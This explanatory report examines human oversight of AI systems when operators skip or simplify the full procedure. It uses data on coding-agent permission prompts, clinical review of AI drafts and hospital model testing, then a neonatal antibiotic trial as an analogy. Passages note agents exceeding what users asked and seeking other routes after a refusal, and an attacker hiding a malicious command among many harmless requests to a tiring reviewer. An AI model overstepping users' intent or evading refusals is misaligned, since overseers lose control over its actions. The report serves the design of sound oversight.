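# Simplified human oversight of AI systems when operators do not carry out the full procedure

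## What does human oversight ask of operators, and how much of it do they do?

Human oversight of artificial intelligence means that people watch an AI system and correct it, overrule it or switch it off when it goes wrong. Hospitals, police forces, employers and software companies rely on it, and some laws require it. The European Union's AI Act, for example, requires it for systems the Act classes as high-risk. The operator is the person or organisation that uses the system and has a duty to oversee it. A doctor who reads an AI-drafted letter before it goes to a patient is an operator, and so is the hospital that employs her.

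The duty of human oversight is usually set out as a written routine, the full procedure, which many operators do not carry out. They are short of time, think the work is pointless, or click "approve" out of habit. Regulators and managers can keep insisting on the full procedure, or they can write a simplified one, with fewer or easier steps, in the hope that people will do it. Medicine has faced the same choice with treatments that patients would not accept and hygiene routines that were too long for a busy ward. Whether simplifying the procedure could protect people better than insisting on the full one depends largely on what the full procedure requires and how much of it operators already do.

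### What the full procedure contains

Rules that require human oversight seldom specify what the work involves. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) proposes a definition drawn from computer science, psychology, philosophy and law. It describes oversight as a deliberate activity that aims to reduce the risks of using an AI system for a specific task, and that consists of monitoring the system and intervening when necessary. "Deliberate" means that somebody has to assign the job to particular people and train them for it, so a colleague who happens to notice an error is not performing oversight.

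One of their examples is software that reads CT scans of the head, highlights regions that may show bleeding and gives a probability for each scan. To oversee it properly, a radiologist must learn before the first patient arrives which scans it handles badly and how far to trust its score. She then checks the output against the scan itself, looking for missed bleeds as well as false alarms. Where she disagrees, she needs the authority to override the software and change the report. If the errors continue, somebody must be able to stop the system, and in this example the clinical lead can suspend it for the affected kinds of case. The radiologist also logs what she changed and why, because a pattern of mistakes often shows only across many patients. Finally, she escalates the pattern to a safety officer or a governance committee, who can restrict the software's use or take the matter to the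 vendor.

Each of these steps achieves little without the others. A radiologist who spots a missed bleed but lacks permission to alter the report has not protected the patient, and a log does not help if no one reads it. Gaube and colleagues list what monitoring and intervention each require. For monitoring, the right information has to reach the overseer, who has to notice it and interpret it correctly. For intervention, she needs authority, skill, willingness and a correct understanding of the situation, and the intervention has to be feasible in the time available. They also judge oversight by whether it makes harm less likely or less severe, not by the number of completed checks. That standard is more demanding than the one most compliance forms apply.

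### Before, during or after the action

Forms of oversight differ in when they happen and differ greatly in how much work they require. One form requires a person to approve each action before the system takes it. For example, a coding agent, which is an AI system that writes and runs software on a user's computer, may ask before every command. The advantage is that no action covered by the rule happens without consent. However, the person's work grows with the number of actions, so a faster system produces a longer queue of requests.

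When a person monitors a system with the power to intervene, the system acts without waiting for them. They watch, ready to take over, like a driver in a car that steers itself on the motorway. People are bad at long stretches of passive watching, as Gaube and colleagues note, and they may have very little time to act. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), by the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, gives the example of a fatal crash in 2016, when a Tesla on Autopilot failed to detect a white truck crossing the road against a bright sky. A person can intervene successfully in such a situation only if they have enough time to react and the interface makes the problem clear.

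In later review of samples, an auditor carefully reads some of the system's past decisions. This takes little effort per decision and can expose faults that no single case reveals, such as a hiring tool that treats one group worse than another. But it comes too late for the people in the sample. The EDPS regards real-time oversight as the most consequential form because the operator can still step in before an output takes effect. An organisation can combine the forms, for example by having a radiologist check each report and a safety officer look at monthly trends.

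### Why the work goes undone

Some operators cannot do what the procedure requires, however diligent they are, because they have too few staff, too little time, no training in how the system fails, or no power to intervene. When schools in England could not hold exams in 2020, the regulator Ofqual used an algorithm to standardise students' grades, and about 40% of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. Ofqual had set up an external advisory group, but according to the EDPS, the group had no power to change how the algorithm was applied.

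Other operators could do the work but will not. They may consider it a waste of effort, perhaps rightly, or their employer may reward speed. Gaube and colleagues mention productivity targets that favour accepting AI outputs quickly over engaging with them critically. Operators who override the machine and turn out to be wrong also have to answer for it personally, and the EDPS suggests that fear of this deters people from using their formal authority.

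People may also comply only nominally, completing the steps of a check without examining anything. A familiar example is ticking "I have read the terms and conditions" without reading them. Nominal compliance is harder to deal with than open refusal because it leaves the same record as a real check. A manager who counts approvals will think the procedure is being followed, and people at later stages take less care because they believe somebody has looked.

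Real cases mix these causes. A clerk with 300 decisions to review in an hour cannot review them, so he clicks through, and the log records his inability as compliance. The right remedy still depends on the cause. Cutting steps may help the clerk, and it may persuade someone whose only objection was the effort, but it would not have helped Ofqual's advisers, who needed a vote.

### Some terms, and a bias

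Medical researchers distinguish between a procedure's efficacy and its effectiveness. Efficacy is how well the procedure works when people follow it as written, for example when they apply sunscreen thickly and reapply it every two hours. Effectiveness is how well it works as people actually use it, which for sunscreen often means one thin coat in the morning. Adherence is the share of occasions on which people follow the procedure, such as the share of evenings on which a patient takes a prescribed antibiotic. A procedure can have excellent efficacy but poor effectiveness, and low adherence is the obvious cause.

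Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough scrutiny, as when a driver follows the satnav past a "road closed" sign. It needs separate treatment because it can make a check ineffective even when someone carries it out.

Dratsch and colleagues measured how wrong suggestions affect radiologists, and the 2026 review *Augmentation or erosion?* treats their experiment as the clearest estimate available. Twenty-seven radiologists read 50 mammograms, each shown with a suggested score on the standard scale for how suspicious an image looks. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which built trust in the system, and twelve of the remaining 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of images correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%, so experience reduced the drop but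 still left a large one. The readers believed the suggestions came from an AI, but no real AI was involved. The result therefore describes how people respond to advice they believe comes from a machine, and a deployed tool with a different error rate might have a smaller or larger effect.

The finding is persuasive because the experimenters knew the right answers, which is rarely the case outside the laboratory. The EDPS cites the police in Durham, in the north of England, who in 2017 began using a tool called HART to sort suspects into low, moderate or high risk of reoffending. Officers kept the final decision and frequently followed the tool, and the EDPS calls this a classic case of automation bias. That may well be right, but officers who weighed every case and found the score reasonable would also have followed it frequently. Agreement with a tool is weak evidence either way unless we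 know how often the tool was wrong.

### Permission prompts in a coding agent

The largest body of usage data on approval of each action has the same problem. It comes from Claude Code, a coding agent sold by Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models. In manual mode, Claude Code asks the user's permission before it runs commands. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that users approve 97% of these prompts. Anthropic suspects that many users click by reflex, and notes that users reject 39% of plans when the agent presents a whole plan for approval.

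The contrast is suggestive, but the two decisions differ. A plan is a readable document about what the user wants built, and people reject a plan because they would prefer a different one. At a prompt, the user decides whether one command may run, and most commands are harmless, as Anthropic itself says. Careful reviewers would therefore also approve most prompts.

Suppose an agent asks each of two users to approve the same 1,000 commands, ten of which are dangerous. The first user reads everything and refuses the ten, plus another twenty that are harmless but unwanted. The second reads nothing and refuses thirty at random. Both approve 97% of the commands, but the first stops all ten dangerous ones and the second stops 0.3 on average. To tell them apart, someone has to plant a dangerous command and see who stops it. Anthropic did this with 1,053 paid testers, and most of them let the command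 through.

Users' settings are in some ways better evidence than their clicks, since a person who turns a prompt off has stopped reviewing it. Anthropic reports that 62% of users have either used the mode that bypasses permission prompts or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, the typed instructions that can do nearly anything on a computer. That figure probably overstates the habit, because a single click months ago seems enough to count. The figure for sessions is stronger evidence, since 25% of interactive sessions start with prompts bypassed, which means users in those sessions are not approving each action even at the start.

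As of June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without asking, and the share was rising by about five percentage points every five weeks. Some of these rules allow any shell command. Many more allow anything run through Python or Node, two common programming tools. Anthropic considers these almost as permissive in practice, since a Python program can delete files as easily as a shell command can. Users with such rules may believe that the prompts still protect them.

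It is hard to say how much of this is negligence. Some people who bypass the prompts may work on an isolated machine where a bad command can do little damage, and the figures do not separate them from people with access to a live customer database. Anthropic also published the figures to justify replacing the prompts with an automated check by default, and nobody outside the company has the logs. Even so, the figures on bypassed sessions and permissive rules describe what users did, whatever their reasons, and they show that a large share of users opted out of a safeguard that, followed in full, requires dozens or hundreds of decisions a day.

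### Doctors and their drafts

Health care research provides a count of the errors that reviewers let through, which the coding data mostly lack. American patients increasingly write to their doctors through online portals, and some hospitals have an AI system draft the reply for the doctor to check and send. Biro and colleagues (2025) tested that check in a simulation, published in *npj Digital Medicine*. According to the summary in PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, 20 primary care doctors from 13 clinics in the Baltimore–Washington area handled 18 patient messages, each with an AI draft. Four of the drafts contained factual mistakes or omissions that could harm the patient.

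On average, the doctors missed two-thirds of the faulty drafts. At least 13 of the 20 missed each one, and only one doctor dealt with all four. Yet 90% of the doctors agreed that the drafts were trustworthy, and 75% agreed that they were safe to use.

A second summary, epocrates' *AI tools help draft patient messages but may introduce critical errors* (2025), adds that doctors submitted 35% to 45% of the faulty drafts unedited. Since they missed the errors in two-thirds of the drafts, they edited roughly a quarter but still sent the error. A hospital that treated edits as proof of review would have counted those cases as successes.

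Twenty doctors answering invented messages are weak evidence for a general rate. They may have been careless because no patient was waiting, or extra careful because researchers would read their replies. Results from live clinics also look rather different. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* (2026) covers 35 studies of AI-drafted replies, and in the real-world pilots among them, clinicians used few of the drafts and nearly always had to edit those they did use. Frequent editing doesn't mean the dangerous errors were removed, and the simulation gives some reason to doubt that they were.

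Editing also takes time. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) describes an analysis of 146,000 portal conversations between 10,105 patients and their primary care doctors at a large rural health system. The researchers built a tool to compare AI replies with what doctors would write. According to Shryock's summary in *AI can sound like a doctor. It can't always think like one* (2026), they found that the drafts often create more editing work than they save. If that holds elsewhere, doctors who follow the full procedure properly lose the time the drafts were supposed to save them, which they could keep by skimming.

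The nearest thing to a direct figure for adherence comes from one hospital in Timișoara, Romania. In *Trusted but Not Fully Verified*, Stoiacovici, Tănase and colleagues (2026) surveyed 126 doctors, nurses and public health specialists, 56 of whom used AI, mostly ChatGPT, at least weekly to write clinical documents such as discharge summaries. These regular users said they checked an average of 70% of the drafts line by line before putting them in the record, and 64% of them had at some point found an error that could have affected a patient's care.

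People tend to overstate their diligence in such surveys, so the true rate of checking may well be lower. Users who trusted the tools more also checked less. The rank correlation was modest, at −0.31 on a scale where −1 would mean that checking always fell as trust rose. A survey taken at one moment cannot show which causes the other. The result is consistent with automation bias, but also with people sensibly turning their attention elsewhere after seeing good drafts.

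### Hospitals and their models

Doctors check individual drafts, while hospitals have a duty to find out whether the system works on their own patients. Nong and colleagues (2025) analysed the answers of 2,425 American acute-care hospitals to a 2023 national survey. About 65% used predictive models, which estimate things like a patient's risk of deteriorating, according to *New study analyzes hospitals' use of AI-assisted predictive tools*, written by McDill (2025) for the lead author's university. Among hospitals with such models, 61% had evaluated them for accuracy and 44% for bias, meaning worse performance for some groups of patients.

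Testing is more common in hospitals with more money and expertise. Hospitals that built their own models were more likely to test them than hospitals that bought them ready-made, and Fierce Healthcare's *Not enough hospitals are testing their predictive AI models for accuracy, bias* reports that local testing was more common in hospitals with higher margins and in those that belonged to a larger health system. This looks much more like inability than unwillingness. A small rural hospital that buys a ready-made model may have nobody who can evaluate it, yet it has the most reason to check, because the model's designers may have had very different patients in mind.

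Evaluation has since become more common. *Adoption of Machine Learning in US Hospital Electronic Health Record Systems* (2025) reports that, among hospitals with machine-learning models, the share that evaluated all or most of them for accuracy rose from 62.6% in 2023 to 70.7% in 2024. The share that did so for bias rose from 45% to 56.9%. In 2024, 58.1% monitored their models after putting them into use. Hospitals reported this information themselves, and a "yes" could mean a thorough statistical study or one meeting with the vendor.

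The amount of AI output to be checked is growing faster. Richwine, Everson and Nong (2026), in *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals*, found that 77% of American hospitals used generative AI, the kind that writes text, in 2025, up from 32% a year earlier. 42% used AI to write patient-portal messages, the task on which the doctors in the simulation missed two out of three faulty drafts. The study measured adoption and does not report how many of those hospitals have ever tested which errors their doctors catch.

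## When does a shorter procedure protect more than a longer one?

A hospital that wants to stop faulty AI drafts from reaching patients can insist on a thorough check, or settle for a lighter one that more of its doctors will do. To choose between them, it needs to know the adherence to each check and two detection rates. A detection rate is the share of harmful outputs that somebody catches. One rate applies when doctors carry out the check as written, the other when they skip or skim it. Skimming still catches something, since even a hurried doctor may notice a tenfold overdose. Together, these numbers give the share of harmful outputs caught overall:

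protection = (adherence × detection rate when people carry out the procedure) + ((1 − adherence) × detection rate when they do not)

### An invented example

Suppose a hospital's AI drafts contain 1,000 dangerous errors a year, spread evenly over the drafts. These numbers and the ones below are invented. The full procedure catches 90% of errors when doctors carry it out, but they do so for only 20% of drafts. In the rest, they catch 10% of errors. Doctors therefore catch 180 errors in the drafts they check fully and 80 in the others, for a total of 260, or 26%.

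Doctors catch only 60% of errors when they carry out a short version, but they carry it out for 80% of drafts. They catch 480 errors that way and another 20 in the drafts they skim. In total they catch 50% of the errors, nearly twice as many as before, even though the short check catches fewer errors per draft than the full one when doctors carry out each.

In this example, the full procedure protects more than the short version if more than 50% of people carry it out. Each extra ten percentage points of adherence to the full procedure adds eight points of protection, and the two procedures protect equally at 50%. In general, the break-even adherence is the short version's adherence multiplied by its gain over skimming, then divided by the full procedure's gain over skimming. Here that is 0.8 × (0.6 − 0.1) ÷ (0.9 − 0.1) = 0.5.

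The 10% figure also affects the comparison. If pharmacists and nurses downstream caught 40% of the errors in skimmed drafts, the full procedure would protect against 50% of errors and the short one against 56%, a difference that would hardly justify changing the policy.

Medical researchers use a similar calculation. *Are we losing the battle against cardiometabolic disease?* proposes to measure a prevention programme by subtracting the outcomes among people who did not comply from the outcomes among people who did, then multiplying the difference by the share who complied. The subtraction is the weak point, because people who follow a health programme faithfully often look after themselves in other ways. Likewise, a doctor who checks every line would probably catch more errors than average even when skimming. Comparing diligent reviewers with careless ones therefore tends to overstate the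 procedure's benefit.

When people are exposed to a risk repeatedly, partial adherence reduces protection by more than multiplying efficacy by adherence would suggest. *Persisting with prevention* models a product that cuts the risk of HIV infection by 75% at each exposure. If people used it 80% of the time, a trial would measure an efficacy of 57%, whereas multiplication gives 60%. At 60% adherence, the trial would measure just over half of the true efficacy. The loss is larger because risk accumulates over exposures, and a single unprotected one can be enough to infect someone.

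Suppose an AI agent that can delete a database attempts ten destructive commands, and a reviewer has a 50% chance of catching each one, independently of the others. The chance of stopping all ten is about one in a thousand. At a 90% detection rate, it is about 35%. If one miss would be a disaster, the organisation probably needs backups and tighter permissions more than it needs either the shorter or the longer procedure.

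### What can overturn the result

The example assumes that the drafts doctors check in full are no more dangerous than the rest. In practice, a doctor with little time may reserve full checks for the drafts that worry her. If the 20% of drafts she reviews in full account for 80% of the harm, the full procedure prevents 74% of it (0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1). The short version would prevent only 57.5%, even if doctors applied it to all of those dangerous drafts and three-quarters of the others.

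Operators may instead be tempted to skip the dangerous cases, because these are often long and complicated. If the fully reviewed 20% of cases carried only 5% of the harm, the full procedure would prevent just 14% of all harm. A hospital that only counts completed checks can't tell whether operators reviewed the dangerous cases or skipped them, so it should weight adherence by the harm at stake.

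Averages also hide differences between operators. Suppose that one doctor in five always follows the full procedure and the others never do. If the diligent doctors switch to the short version, their detection rate falls from 90% to 60%, and their patients are worse off even though the hospital as a whole does better. The hospital could avoid this by making the short version the minimum and letting the diligent doctors continue with the full one. If they did, overall protection would be 56% instead of 50%, but some of them will reasonably conclude that the hospital no longer thinks the extra steps matter, and may stop doing them.

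Adherence to the short version may also decline over time. People may pay attention to a new routine at first and later go back to clicking through it. In the example, the short version protects more than the full one until its adherence falls from 80% to 32%. But doctors could also keep completing the form while reading less carefully. If the detection rate dropped from 60% to 30%, the short version would lose its advantage even though recorded adherence was still 80%.

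*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) suggests watching for reviews that get shorter while the approval rate stays the same, or that take no longer when the agent's work becomes more complex. These are useful warning signs, but reviewers also get faster as they learn where to look.

### Could people do more of the full procedure?

A shorter procedure also has to protect more than the full one does after serious attempts to get people to follow it, which is a harder test than outperforming a full procedure that people neglect. Such attempts have a mixed record in medicine. *Cost effectiveness of a computer-delivered intervention to improve HIV medication adherence* relies on an estimate that the programme raised adherence by an average of 10% among patients whose adherence had been below 85%. In the invented example, a gain of ten percentage points in adherence would raise the full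 procedure's figure from 26% to 34%, well short of 50%.

Other programmes have no measurable effect. In *Impact of an intervention program on drug adherence*, a randomised trial with ulcerative colitis patients in Brazil, 17 of the 43 patients in the programme reached the highest level of adherence after six months, compared with 18 of the 40 in the control group. A trial that small could have missed a modest benefit, but it gives no reason to expect an increase from 20% to 50%.

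Oversight of AI may have more room for improvement than pill-taking, because the tools are often bad. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports about agents working on users' files. Auto-approval played a part in 80 of them, and some of these users had turned the prompts off to avoid answering hundreds in a session. In 31 reports, the prompt lacked information the user needed. For example, a request to run a Python setup script looks routine, but approving it permits whatever code the script contains. More diligence would not have helped much in those 31 cases. A prompt that lists the files about to change could raise the detection rate without adding a step.

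Staffing and training can also help. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* recommends rotating people between tasks, having them practise regularly without AI, and giving the oversight role to people with the expertise to judge the output. These measures cost money, so a fair comparison would require equal spending on them and on designing, testing and maintaining the shorter procedure.

### Which steps to cut

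Shortening a procedure is less risky when few people follow it, because a smaller rise in adherence then makes up for the lower detection rate. Suppose that dropping a step lowers the detection rate from 90% to 80% among people who follow the procedure, and that people who skim detect 10% of problems with either version. If 20% of people follow the full procedure, the shorter one matches its overall detection rate once adherence reaches about 23%. If 80% follow it, adherence would have to reach about 91%.

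The right steps to drop are those that catch little that the remaining steps would miss, relative to the effort they take. The share of errors a step catches by itself can mislead badly. Take another invented case, in which a doctor has three ways to check an AI-written discharge summary containing some of the 100 errors the hospital sees in a month:

| Step | Errors caught alone | Minutes |
|---|---|---|
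| Compare the summary with the patient's notes | 60 | 6 |
| Reread the summary for anything odd | 50 | 4 |
| Check doses against the prescription chart | 20 | 2 |

A step's value depends on which other steps stay, so a hospital should compare whole combinations. Suppose that 45 of the 50 errors caught by rereading would also turn up in the comparison with the notes, and that neither step finds any of the 20 dose errors. Once the doctor has compared the notes, rereading catches only five more errors in four minutes, while checking doses catches 20 more in two. She should drop the rereading, which leaves her with 80 errors caught in eight minutes instead of 85 in twelve. If she has only six minutes, however, rereading and checking doses would catch 70 errors, more than comparing the notes alone.

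Radiotherapy clinics have real data of this kind. *Quality Control Quantification (QCQ)* (2012) drew on 4,407 incidents that staff at two academic clinics had logged over several years. None had harmed a patient, but 292 could have been serious. For those 292 and 30 minor incidents, the researchers judged which of 15 common checks could have caught each one. The best single check, a physicist's review of the treatment plan, could have caught 63%, and each of the others less than 50%. A combination of seven checks could have caught 97%, and adding more did not increase that share. Some checks, including a standard test of the radiation beams before treatment, added little.

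This may be a strong case for dropping half the list, but "could have caught" describes efficacy, because it assumes that staff carry out each check properly. Overlapping checks that would be wasteful if everyone did them well become valuable when people often skip one. The incidents also came from voluntary reports, so they exclude errors that nobody noticed, some of which a seemingly redundant check might have caught. The researchers want confirmation from a larger database. Some steps in hand disinfection also proved redundant, and that evidence comes from trials.

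Some steps work only together, such as the radiologist logging her corrections and the safety officer reading the log. A hospital that tests each step alone would conclude that both are useless. If it instead removes one step at a time from the complete procedure, each will appear responsible for the pair's entire benefit. The hospital has to compare the procedure with both steps to the procedure with neither.

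The theory of the second best, from economics, is a general result about such interactions. Richard Lipsey and Kelvin Lancaster showed in 1956 that when one condition of an ideal outcome fails, meeting the others is not necessarily best. Wiens (2019), in *The General Theory of Second Best Is More General Than You Think*, explains that the mathematics applies to optimisation problems in general, so long as the conditions interact. In oversight, once nobody reads the log, filling it in faithfully may only waste time. But *On Lipsey and Lancaster and Wiens on the theory of second best* points out that the theorem doesn't show that staying close to the ideal is generally wrong. There is also no safe default for people who don't know how the parts interact. The economist Yew-Kwang Ng proposed following the ideal rules in that situation, but Lipsey (2012), in *A Critique of Ng's Third-Best Theory*,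 replied that Ng's own assumptions favour keeping the existing arrangement, whatever it is.

### Giving steps to the machine

A person's procedure can sometimes be shortened without losing checks, because software can take over the routine comparisons that people get bored doing. *Development and evaluation of an automated report‐based chart checking tool* (Semeniuk and Wroe, 2026) describes such a program for radiotherapy. One professional guide lists 135 items for a physicist to check before treatment. The tool compares more than fifty plan parameters in about ten seconds and leaves questions of judgement to the physicist, such as whether the plan matches what the doctor intended.

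The developers also ran the tool on 159 plans that physicists had already approved, and it found errors in about 37% of them. Many were mismatches between the type of imaging the doctor prescribed and the type staff had scheduled, which makes the figure less alarming. The error rate also depends on what the tool checks. In plans the physicists had not yet reviewed, it rose from about 25% to about 55% when the developers added the imaging check. Even so, the physicists had missed errors that a simple comparison finds every time. Patients benefit most if physicists spend the time they save on harder questions rather than on more plans.

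For coding agents, the machine's part can be a sandbox, a sealed-off area of the computer where commands can do only limited damage. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) cites Anthropic's figure that approving commands automatically inside a sandbox cut the number of prompts in Claude Code by 84%. The protection then depends on whoever set up the sandbox. If it includes the folder with the customer records, the user gets very little protection in place of the prompts.

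### One plan instead of many actions

A person can also approve the agent's plan once instead of approving every command. Answering 200 approval prompts at five seconds each takes about 17 minutes, and most prompts show a single line of code with no context. A plan may take two minutes to read and shows what the commands are for. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* counts plans among the most informative things that agents present for approval.

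An agent may not follow the plan that the user reviewed. Participants in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners decide what to permit, had seen agents do more than they had asked for while staying within their permissions. Agents also look for another route after a user refuses a request. Plan review therefore works as a substitute only if software holds the agent to the plan or brings the user back when the agent departs from it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes plan review as one of several tools that operators can combine, including warnings about irreversible actions and the ability to redirect an agent mid-task.

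### Checking a sample

Sampling suits faults that repeat. If a hiring tool makes the same mistake in 10% of its decisions, an auditor who reads 50 decisions at random has a more than 99% chance of seeing at least one example. If the mistake occurs once in 1,000 decisions, her chance is about 5%, and sampling doesn't help anyone whose case she didn't read.

*Risk-adapted monitoring is not inferior to extensive on-site monitoring* (Brosteanu, Schwarz and colleagues, 2017) tested reduced checking at 213 hospitals and clinics in 11 medical trials. Under the usual practice, monitors visited and compared every patient's data with the original records. At sites assigned to the reduced version, monitors confirmed that every patient existed and had consented, but checked other key data for only a sample of patients. In most trials, the sample was at least 20% of patients, or 50% at sites with noticeable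 problems. Independent auditors, who did not know which version a site had received, then looked for serious breaches of the rules.

This was a non-inferiority trial, which tests whether a new procedure is worse than the old one by more than a margin fixed in advance. The reduced version was within that margin. Extensive monitoring took 2.7 times as much time on site and could have lowered the frequency of serious findings by at most 8.2%.

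However, auditors found at least one serious breach for 996 of the 1,618 patients they examined, while the researchers had planned for a rate of 5% to 10%. With breaches this common, the two procedures may have performed equally well because neither did much, rather than because both worked. Brosteanu and colleagues suspect that complicated or poorly justified trial rules caused many of the breaches, which no amount of monitoring would fix. They also excluded high-risk trials, where reduced monitoring would have been nearly as extensive as full monitoring, so the result is little evidence about cutting checks in such trials.

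### Full review where the risk is high

An operator can reserve the full procedure for the cases that could do the most harm. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes how this works for agents. Software blocks actions listed as dangerous and allows those listed as safe, and a person decides on the rest. The designer sorts actions by how much damage they could do and whether they can be undone. For instance, an agent can read a file without approval but should wait for a person's decision before deleting the only copy. AI systems that sort mammograms by risk apply the same idea to patients.

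Sending reviewers fewer actions may keep them alert as well as save time. In *Oversight Has a Capacity*, Turan (2026) simulated a reviewer who makes no mistakes for the first 50 requests, then becomes two percentage points less reliable with each further request, down to 20%. When all 125 test actions went to the reviewer, 39% of the dangerous ones got through. Sending 72% of the actions worked best, letting 22% of the dangerous ones through. For a reviewer who tired after ten requests, sending 64% worked best, but more than half of the dangerous actions still got through.

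Turan invented the fatigue curve and tested no people, so the simulation shows only what would follow if reviewers tired in this way. About two-thirds of the test actions were dangerous, far more than in ordinary coding, so the 64% and 72% are useless as targets. Still, the detection rate in the formula is probably not fixed for a given procedure and may fall as the number of reviews rises. An attacker could exploit this by hiding one malicious command among many harmless requests.

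This approach depends on sorting cases correctly by risk. *Generating evidence on a risk-based monitoring approach in the academic setting* examined 43 medical studies that used the same risk classes as Brosteanu and colleagues. Monitors found fewer problems in the high-risk studies, despite visiting them more often, probably because closer regulation had forced the people running those studies to plan carefully. The extra visits can still be justified, because a rare error in a dangerous study can matter more than ten in a safe one. But cases labelled low-risk may contain more errors than the label suggests, and an operator who stops reading them altogether will miss those errors.

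## How was simpler treatment tested for infants whose families refuse hospital?

Calculations about partial adherence are useful only if someone has measured how well the shorter procedure works. Researchers have measured this in unusual detail for babies under two months old who may have a severe bacterial infection. The World Health Organization (WHO) advised health workers to send these babies to hospital for at least seven days of antibiotic injections, using gentamicin and either penicillin or ampicillin.

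*Simplified antibiotic regimens for treatment of clinical severe infection* (Mir, Nisar and colleagues, 2016) reports that up to three-quarters of families in Karachi, Pakistan, refused hospital care even when transport and treatment were free. A long stay far from home costs a very poor family a lot even if the hospital charges nothing, and some parents doubted that the care would be good. According to WHO's *Managing possible serious bacterial infection in young infants* (2015), babies whose families refused went without treatment, and some died of infections that antibiotics might have cured.

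In 2007, experts meeting in London called for trials of simpler treatment for infants whose families refuse hospital. A local clinic could give the standard antibiotics, but that took two injections a day for a week. A simpler treatment would replace some of the injections with oral medicine.

### A simpler treatment that did harm

In an early trial in Karachi, more babies died on a simpler treatment. According to WHO, one group got both injections every day, while another got the gentamicin injections with co-trimoxazole, an antibiotic taken by mouth. Treatment failed in 9.9% of the first group and 18.2% of the second. Within two weeks, 1.5% of the first group (about two babies) and 7.3% of the second (about ten) had died. Each group had fewer than 150 babies, so the true increase in deaths could have been anywhere from about one to eleven percentage points.

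The second group needed half as many injections, but adherence was about 60% in both groups. The simpler treatment therefore caused additional deaths and had almost no benefit.

### The Karachi trial

Mir and colleagues ran a much larger trial, the Simplified Antibiotic Therapy Trial (SATT), in five poor settlements on the Karachi coast from 2010 to 2013. Community health workers looked for sick babies on home visits, and some families came to the clinics on their own. A clinician examined each baby and recommended hospital for those with signs of severe infection, such as fever or difficulty breathing. The clinician offered a place in the trial only if the family refused hospital. Of the 2,780 families with an eligible baby, 63 agreed to hospital and 264 declined to take part. The other 2,453 joined the trial.

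The researchers excluded the babies who most needed a hospital, including those who weighed less than 1.5 kg, had major malformations, or showed any sign of critical illness. If the parents of a critically ill baby still refused hospital after further counselling, the clinic offered the full course of 14 injections outside the trial.

The trial compared three treatments. The reference group received all 14 injections. A second group received seven injections of gentamicin, with amoxicillin by mouth in place of penicillin. The third received gentamicin and penicillin injections for two days, four in total, and then amoxicillin for five days.

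Families were responsible for very little of the treatment. Staff gave the injections and the morning dose of amoxicillin at the clinic, and a health worker took the evening dose to the baby's home. If the baby vomited within half an hour, it got the dose again. Clinicians examined every baby daily for the first eight days and twice more in the following week. They counted the treatment as a failure if, within a week, the baby died, went to hospital, got worse, needed a different antibiotic or had a serious side effect. Signs of infection that persisted to day 4, came back or newly appeared also counted as failure.

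### How to show that a treatment is not much worse

A trial that finds no difference between two treatments has not necessarily shown that they work equally well. Suppose each treatment fails in two of 20 babies. The observed difference is zero, but its 95% confidence interval runs from about 19 percentage points in favour of one treatment to 19 in favour of the other. Such an interval is calculated by a method that captures the true difference in 95% of trials. With an interval this wide, one treatment could be far worse without anyone noticing.

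In a non-inferiority trial, like the earlier one on monitoring visits, the new treatment passes only if the worst value in the confidence interval for the difference in failure rates is below the margin. Mir and colleagues set the margin at five percentage points. They expected the standard injections to fail in 10% of babies, so they wanted to rule out a failure rate of 15% with the new treatment, which would be 50% more failures.

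We cannot determine from statistics whether five points is acceptable. A treatment that fails five points more often than the injections could still be very valuable for a baby who would otherwise get nothing, but it would be a loss for one whose family would have accepted all 14 injections.

The margin also largely determines how many people a trial needs. If both treatments fail at the same rate, p, the approximate number in each group is:

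n per group = (1.96 + 1.28)² × 2p(1 − p) ÷ margin²

The 1.96 comes from the 95% confidence interval, and the 1.28 gives an equally good treatment a 90% chance of passing. With p = 0.10 and a margin of 0.05, the formula gives 10.5 × 0.18 ÷ 0.0025, or about 756 babies per group. Mir and colleagues planned for 750. Halving the margin would quadruple the number to about 3,000, which is one reason researchers are tempted to choose wide margins.

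SATT's full title calls it an equivalence trial. Strictly, an equivalence trial must show that the new treatment is neither much worse nor much better, with the whole confidence interval inside the margin on both sides. SATT's criterion applied only to the worse side, so in practice it was a non-inferiority test. This suited the trial's purpose, because a simpler treatment that worked better would also be acceptable.

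### Which babies to count

Some families in any trial miss doses or visits, and researchers have to decide how to include them in the analysis. An intention-to-treat analysis counts everyone in the group they were assigned to, even if they didn't follow the treatment. A per-protocol analysis counts only those who followed their assigned treatment closely enough.

Researchers who want to show that a new drug is better usually rely on intention-to-treat analysis. People who don't follow their assigned treatment tend to make the groups more alike, so a difference that still shows up is more convincing. In a non-inferiority trial, the same effect makes it easier for the new drug to pass. Suppose a new drug fails in 20% of babies and the old one in 10%. If half the families assigned to the new drug obtain the old one instead, the failure rate in their group falls to 15%, and the new drug looks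 only five percentage points worse. If all of them did, the two drugs would look identical.

Mir and colleagues therefore made per-protocol analysis their primary one. It included babies who received every dose for the first three days and at least half of each drug's doses after that, or the equivalent up to when treatment failed. Staff also had to have seen the baby often enough. 2,251 babies (92%) qualified.

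| Treatment | Injections | Failed, per-protocol | Difference in points (95% interval) | Failed, intention-to-treat | Difference in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penicillin and gentamicin (reference) | 14 | 12.0% | – | 11.8% | – |
| Gentamicin and oral amoxicillin | 7 | 10.1% | −1.9 (−5.1 to 1.3) | 9.9% | −1.9 (−4.9 to 1.1) |
| Both injections for two days, then oral amoxicillin | 4 | 13.1% | 1.1 (−2.3 to 4.5) | 13.6% | 1.8 (−1.5 to 5.0) |

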